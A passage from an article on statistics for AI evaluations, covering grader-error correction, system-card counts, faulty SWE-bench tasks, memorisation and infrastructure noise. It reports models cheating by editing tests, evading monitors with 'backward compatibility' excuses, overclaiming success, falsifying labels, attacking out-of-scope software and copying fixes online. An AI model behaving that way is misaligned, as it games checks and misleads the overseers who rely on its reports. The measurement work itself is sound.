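| Corrected, with 200 honest reports and 100 overclaims labelled | 2.3% | 1.6 points | 0% to 5.4% |
| Corrected, with 2,000 honest reports and 100 overclaims labelled | 2.3% | 0.9 points | 0.5% to 4.1% |

The uncorrected interval is narrow but excludes the true rate. With a calibration set of 300, the corrected interval reaches down to zero, so the evaluator could not be sure that the model overclaims at all. (The full formula from Lee and colleagues adds a few imaginary results to each count, as the Wilson interval does, and gives 0% to 5.2%.)

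Nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from specificity, because when overclaims are rare, a small error in the false-flag rate applies to almost every report. Labelling more honest reports therefore reduces the uncertainty much more than labelling more overclaims does. For this grader and observed rate, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labelling work gives about ten honest reports per overclaim.

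In simulations with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

The correction does not always make a model grader worth using. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven graders tested was accurate enough to beat using the same human labels alone. The paper's formula implies that rare events are especially hard. Even with sensitivity and specificity both at 97% and unlimited graded reports, the corrected grader gives a less precise estimate than a random sample labelled by people once the true rate is below about 3.4%.

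It is usually better to combine the two by having people read every flagged report. In the invented example, they would read 50 reports and find that about 21 were real overclaims. Dividing 2.1% by the sensitivity of 90% again gives 2.3%, but the standard error falls to 0.5 points. False flags no longer contribute, so the estimate only has to correct for overclaims the grader missed.

The correction assumes that the grader is as accurate on the test reports as on the calibration set. *ImpossibleBench* shows that this assumption can fail badly. Every pass on its tasks is cheating, so it measures sensitivity directly. Zhong and colleagues' language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. The monitors missed some SWE-bench cheating because the agent justified the forbidden behaviour as "backward compatibility". An evaluator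 who calibrated on short problems and then graded work on large codebases would miss a lot of cheating.

A grader that is equally accurate on two models shrinks the observed difference between them but does not reverse it. With the figures above, the observed difference would be 87% of the true one. A grader that is better at catching one model's cheating can show a difference between models that cheat equally often. If A and B both cheat on 10% of tasks and the grader catches 90% of A's cheating but 50% of B's, with 97% specificity for both, it flags A on 11.7% of tasks and B on 7.7%. This could easily happen, since models cheat in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests made up over 79% of the Claude models' cheating, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. The calibration set should therefore include reports from both models, with sensitivity estimated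 separately for each.

### Counts in a current system card

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives enough counts to apply these methods. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final turn of each task with simulated tools. A monitor then rated the severity of any misbehaviour on a scale that ends at 4. It rated 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's at 3 or more. Severity 3 covers actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

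The result of a paired test depends on how many tasks led to flags for both models, but here the difference is significant whatever that number is. With no overlap, the split is 73 to 34 and p is below 0.001, and any overlap strengthens the result. If the tasks are independent, the 53% reduction has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69%.

The absolute rates are less certain because they depend on the monitor. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless responses, each model would have about 27 false flags. The real counts would then be about 7 and 46, a more than sixfold difference instead of a twofold one. OpenAI has seen false flags at severity 4, so some at severity 3 are likely.

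The card also reports results from outside testers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had Astra label data in a simulated research project. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In 20,000 further runs, where the prompt explained the harm false labels would do, Astra falsified labels in none of them. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which it could attack outside software projects. Astra attacked them in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

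| Result in OpenAI's card | Count | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 or more, Astra | 34 of 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.045% to 0.088% |
| Severity 3 or more, Sol | 73 of 54,218 | 0.135% | 0.107% to 0.169% |
| False labels, Astra | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.11% to 0.27% |
| False labels, Sol | 36 of 100 | 36% | 27% to 46% |
| False labels, Astra, harm explained | 0 of 20,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.02% |
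| Out-of-scope attacks, Astra | 60 of 499 | 12% | 9.5% to 15.2% |
| Out-of-scope attacks, Astra, stricter wording | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.4% |

The intervals for false labels are narrow because they come from many runs, but all those runs simulate the same project. Further runs of it would not show how often Astra falsifies labels in other work. OpenAI notes a similar limit in a test where Astra never attacked a planted decoy. The test used only two such decoys, and a rate of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

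On coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to provoke dishonesty, it reports that Sol's final messages were misleading four times as often as Astra's. Readers need the counts to judge this ratio. On the same tasks, 4 cases against 1 would give a p-value of 0.38, while 40 against 10 would be very strong evidence of a difference.

### A reporting table

This invented example lists every outcome for the running comparison on 500 benign coding tasks, with one run each. It also includes 200 separate requests that a model should refuse. The two columns before the p-value count the cases where only one model had the outcome.

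| Invented example | Model A | Model B | Only A | Only B | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 315 of 500: 63.0% (58.7 to 67.1) | 290 of 500: 58.0% (53.6 to 62.2) | 75 | 50 | 0.031 |
| Failed and admitted | 160 of 500: 32.0% (28.1 to 36.2) | 165 of 500: 33.0% (29.0 to 37.2) | 45 | 50 | 0.68 |
| Overclaimed | 10 of 500: 2.0% (1.1 to 3.6) | 25 of 500: 5.0% (3.4 to 7.3) | 6 | 21 | 0.006 |
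| Cheated | 5 of 500: 1.0% (0.4 to 2.3) | 12 of 500: 2.4% (1.4 to 4.1) | 4 | 11 | 0.12 |
| Refused a benign task | 10 of 500: 2.0% (1.1 to 3.6) | 8 of 500: 1.6% (0.8 to 3.1) | 5 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Refused a request it should refuse | 192 of 200: 96.0% (92.3 to 98.0) | 198 of 200: 99.0% (96.4 to 99.7) | 1 | 7 | 0.07 |
| False reports of success, per report of success | 15 of 330: 4.5% (2.8 to 7.4) | 37 of 327: 11.3% (8.3 to 15.2) | – | – | not paired |

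The first five rows add up to 500 for each model, so readers can work out any other rate they need. The last row assumes that the models reported success whenever they cheated. It has no paired test because the two models reported success on different tasks.

If the evaluator named the pass rate as the main outcome in advance, its p-value of 0.031 needs no correction for multiple testing. If all six tested outcomes had equal status, only the difference in overclaiming would remain significant after Holm's correction, with an adjusted p-value of 0.036.

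The notes under such a table should give the exact prompt, say whether the model could stop and ask for help, and explain how the pass rate counts refusals and cheating. They should also describe the grader. Suppose people read every report that the grader flagged, plus a random 200 that it did not flag, and found no missed overclaims among the 200. The grader could still have missed overclaims in up to about 1.5% of the unflagged reports. For model A, that could mean about seven overclaims in addition to the ten in the table.

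## Errors that more tasks and runs do not remove

Suppose that A and B are equally good, but something in the evaluation adds 3 points to A's score, such as a faulty test, a task that A saw in training or a bigger machine. An error of this kind is a bias. Noise raises a score on one run and lowers it on the next, so it averages out. A bias points the same way every time, so a larger sample only measures it more precisely. The two combine like this:

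typical error of the lead = √(bias² + standard error²).

More tasks shrink only the second term. With the variances of the running example and one run per task, the 3-point bias gives these results:

| Invented example: equal models, 3-point bias towards A | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Chance of a "significant" difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks | 4.9 points | −6.6 to 12.6 | 9% |
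| 500 tasks | 2.2 points | −1.3 to 7.3 | 28% |
| 2,000 tasks | 1.1 points | 0.9 to 5.1 | 78% |
| 5,000 tasks | 0.7 points | 1.6 to 4.4 | 99% |

An evaluator with 5,000 tasks is almost certain to report a difference between two equal models.

### Two audits of SWE-bench suites

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the suite's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose the tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a second team checked every fault they reported. They found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model:

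- On 49 tasks the tests were too narrow, meaning that they insisted on one way of writing the solution. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the request never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- On 26 tasks the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for things the request left out. One original fix solved three reported problems, but the task describes only one of them and the tests cover all three.
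- Seven tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that OpenAI audited. Its selection favoured faulty tasks, because a good model is likely to keep failing a task that rejects correct patches. At least 16.4% of the whole suite (82 tasks) is faulty, and the 362 tasks left out of the audit may include more. The selection also tended to miss the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong patches, because models usually pass those tasks.

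OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that suite in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the suite). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). This audit also counted misleading requests and tests that check too little. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

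*SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or removed far more of the same tasks, 480 of the 731. For 228 of these, the repairs were mainly to the grading files or the environment. Another 141 had tests that required something missing from the request. A count of "faulty tasks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition used.

### When faulty tasks favour one model

Let *f* be the share of faulty tasks, *δ* A's lead on the sound ones, and *a* and *b* the two models' pass rates on the faulty ones. Then

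measured lead = (1 − *f*) × *δ* + *f* × (*a* − *b*).

If no model can pass the faulty tasks, or every model passes them, the second term is zero. With 16.4% faulty tasks, a five-point lead shrinks to 4.2 points. The faulty tasks produce no disagreements, so only 418 of the 500 tasks can help distinguish the models. The evaluator loses some statistical power, but the expected difference between two equal models is still zero.

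The faulty tasks bias the comparison when *a* and *b* differ. If A passes just 15 more of the 82 faulty tasks than B, the bias is 3 points. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on the full suite. One of them requires a parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't in the request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. An equally good programmer who didn't know about the parameter would probably fail the task. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 31 tasks other companies' models solve, so the bias in any particular comparison is unknown.

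Tests that accept wrong patches can also inflate one model's score more than another's. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, partly by generating plausible wrong patches and adding tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the passing patches from the top thirty entries. The leader fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and the runner-up from 77.4% to 65.4%, so a 1.4-point lead became a 3.2-point deficit. Part of this reversal may be the winner's curse, since the entry ranked first is more likely to have gained from errors in the old tests. Some rejections may also be mistakes, because a language model wrote the new tests.

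Estimates of this problem depend on how thoroughly people look for it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that scores on Verified were overstated by 2.3%, while Yu and colleagues found an average drop of 14.6 points. Even a few wrong patches can matter when scores are close. *UTBoost* (2025) found seven from the leader at the time and three from the runner-up, enough to cancel a lead of four tasks.

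### Memorised tasks

The original fixes for most of these tasks are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. This shows that the models had seen those tasks in training, but not how much that raised their scores.

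Tests of recall also need a baseline, because a model can guess well. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models gave the correct file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for other code. The difference between these figures is better evidence of memory than the 76% alone.

Memory biases a comparison only if it helps one model more than the other. One way to check is to use fresh tasks, such as those in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which experts write from scratch instead of collecting old fixes. A low score on fresh tasks doesn't prove that a model had memorised the old ones, since the fresh tasks may simply be harder. Comparing A's lead on old tasks with its lead on fresh ones is more informative, but it takes many fresh tasks. With the invented variances, 500 old tasks and 110 fresh ones, the standard error of the change in A's lead is √(0.24/500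 + 0.24/110), or 5.2 points, so only a change of about 14 points or more would be reliably detectable.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made mutants of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs did. They rewrote the requests, renamed the projects' files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the fault.

| Pass rate in % | Original | All changes | Drop in points |
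|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 |

The drops were unequal, and GPT-5.4-mini went from 2.2 points ahead of GPT 5.1 to 0.6 behind. Renaming accounted for most of the decline. Rewording the request alone left the scores of two of the three models tested unchanged and lowered the third's by 2 points. An evaluator who only rewords requests could therefore easily miss this kind of dependence.

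A model might also do worse because the new names are less descriptive, as when Django's "QuerySet" becomes "LedgerSuite". To check this, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its pass rate stayed at 17.3%. This supports the memory explanation, but the test is small and covers one model. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes on Verified, and the same proportional loss on the newer tasks would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

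Tests on mutants also can't distinguish a model's memory of a particular fix from its general familiarity with a project. Only the familiarity helps users, for example when they work on Django.

Raghavendra and colleagues report that Anthropic excluded tasks with signs of memorisation from the headline scores of Opus 4.7. An evaluator comparing two models has to drop such tasks for both.

An agent that looks up a fix during the test gains the same unfair advantage, but the evaluator can block the lookup. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a model that copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. In a separate repair of the suite that also blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. Run noise alone would have produced similar numbers in both directions.

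### Scaffolds, time limits and machines

A coding agent installs software, runs tests and waits for results, so its score also depends on the machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by running the same model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the recommended processor time and memory and killed any task that went over. The loosest set no limit.

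| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended resources, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended resources | 2.1% | within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks it would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that let it do things it otherwise couldn't, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

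A tight memory limit can favour one model even when both get the same machine. On one task, some models run out of memory because they start by installing a full set of data-science packages, while others avoid this by writing the mathematics from scratch. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for all its own models but varied in size, and it did not test other companies' models rigorously. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the settings are published and match.

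Time limits can cause a similar error. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the 50-minute limit, and 65 of them still passed. If the other 13 had also passed, Gemini would have scored 2 points higher, matching GPT-6 Astra. So the time limit could explain the whole gap, though some of those 13 runs would probably have failed even with more time.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also ran three models in three scaffolds. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.3 by 1.9 points in one scaffold and 1.3 in another, but trailed by 0.6 in the third. The paper attributes 0.36% of the variance in individual pass-or-fail results to particular pairings of model and scaffold. At an average pass rate of 94%, that corresponds to a typical shift of about 1.4 points in a model's score, and adding tasks does not reduce this shift.

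### Faults shared by a whole run

If a server is slow all afternoon, every task in that run suffers, so averaging over more tasks does not remove the error. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but has not measured the effect.

Suppose that conditions on a given day typically move a model's whole score by 1 point, and that A and B run on different days. If each model's tasks are spread evenly over *S* days, the variance of A's lead, in squared points, is

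2,400 / *N* + 2 / *S*,

where the first term is the usual 0.24 per task. With 500 tasks and one day each, the standard error is 2.6 points. With 50,000 tasks it is still 1.4 points, and a formula or bootstrap based on the tasks would give 0.2. Spreading the original 500 tasks over five days lowers the standard error to 2.3 points at no extra cost. Running A and B side by side also helps, because conditions that affect both models equally then cancel.

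Repeating runs on different days does not remove a permanent fault in the grader. The original grader of SWE-bench Pro could not install its tests if an agent had edited certain files that the tests also changed. As a result, 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed, and a correct patch that edited those files would have failed every time. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* removed the error by repairing the grader.

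### Varying the prompt and the grader on purpose

An evaluator who uses one prompt and one grader model can't tell how far either has shifted the result. With several of each, the shifts become visible as differences between results, and the evaluator can measure them and average over them. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, builds a method on this idea. Leaving out the terms for combinations, the variance of an average score is

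item variance / *N* + prompt variance / *V* + grader variance / *M*,

for *N* items, *V* prompt wordings and *M* graders. With one prompt and one grader, the last two terms stay at full size however large *N* becomes.

Messing tested this on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using five prompt wordings and three grader models. He took the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time. They had narrowed around the wrong number. Intervals that averaged over prompts and graders and allowed for their variation kept at least 95% coverage. (The true value came from the same prompts and graders, which made this an easy test for them.)

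The choice of grader matters most when a language model does the grading. On 141 safety items, the choice among three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Three graders give only a rough estimate, but the difference is large. On MMLU, which is graded with an answer key, the questions accounted for about 80% and the wording for 2.7%. Honesty and refusal rates probably also depend heavily on the grader. Pass rates don't depend on a grader model, because a program runs the tests, but they can still depend heavily on the scaffold.

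Messing treats the scaffold as part of the prompt. From 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six scaffolds, he estimates that the pairing of model and scaffold typically shifts a score by 3.5 points. When two models are tested in one scaffold, this shift alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of 3.5 × √2, or 4.9 points. One model would have to lead by more than 9.7 points to support a claim that it is better across scaffolds in general. Averaging over six scaffolds lowers the required lead to about 4 points. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, and Messing's intervals separated none.

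The wider interval is right only for a claim that covers other scaffolds. Variation also can't reveal an error that all the graders share. If every grader misses the same kind of cheating, they will agree with one another and still be wrong, and only checking against human labels, as in the correction for grader error, can show it. (Messing works under contract for MLCommons, which publishes the safety benchmark he analysed, and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind.)

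### Checks to report beside the interval

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* names three conditions for treating a pass as evidence of ability: the tasks match the intended work, the model had no earlier access to the solution, and the grader rejects wrong answers. A confidence interval covers none of them, so a report of A's lead should also include the following:

- How many tasks people inspected for faults, how they chose them, and A's lead without the faulty ones. In the invented 500-task comparison, reviewers could read the 125 tasks on which the models disagree, without knowing which model passed, and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because weak tests can also hide a disagreement.
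- A's lead on tasks newer than both models' training data, or on mutants that change the code as well as the request, with its own interval.
- The scaffold, prompt, time limit, network access and machine, including both the guaranteed memory and the point at which the system kills a task. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* publishes its hardware settings with its scores.
- The number of timeouts, crashes and infrastructure errors for each model.
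- The dates of the runs, and whether A and B ran side by side.
- The range of A's lead across prompts, scaffolds and graders, or a statement that the evaluator used only one of each.
- The version of the suite. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions so that users can tell whether a change requires new runs, new grading of old runs or neither. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* keeps a similar log, which records that a new scaffold in February 2026 raised scores significantly.

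If the checks cannot rule out a bias of up to 3 points in either direction, the evaluator can extend the interval by 3 points at each end. In the 500-task example, A's lead of 5 points has an interval from 0.6 to 9.4. The extended interval runs from −2.4 to 12.4, which now includes zero.
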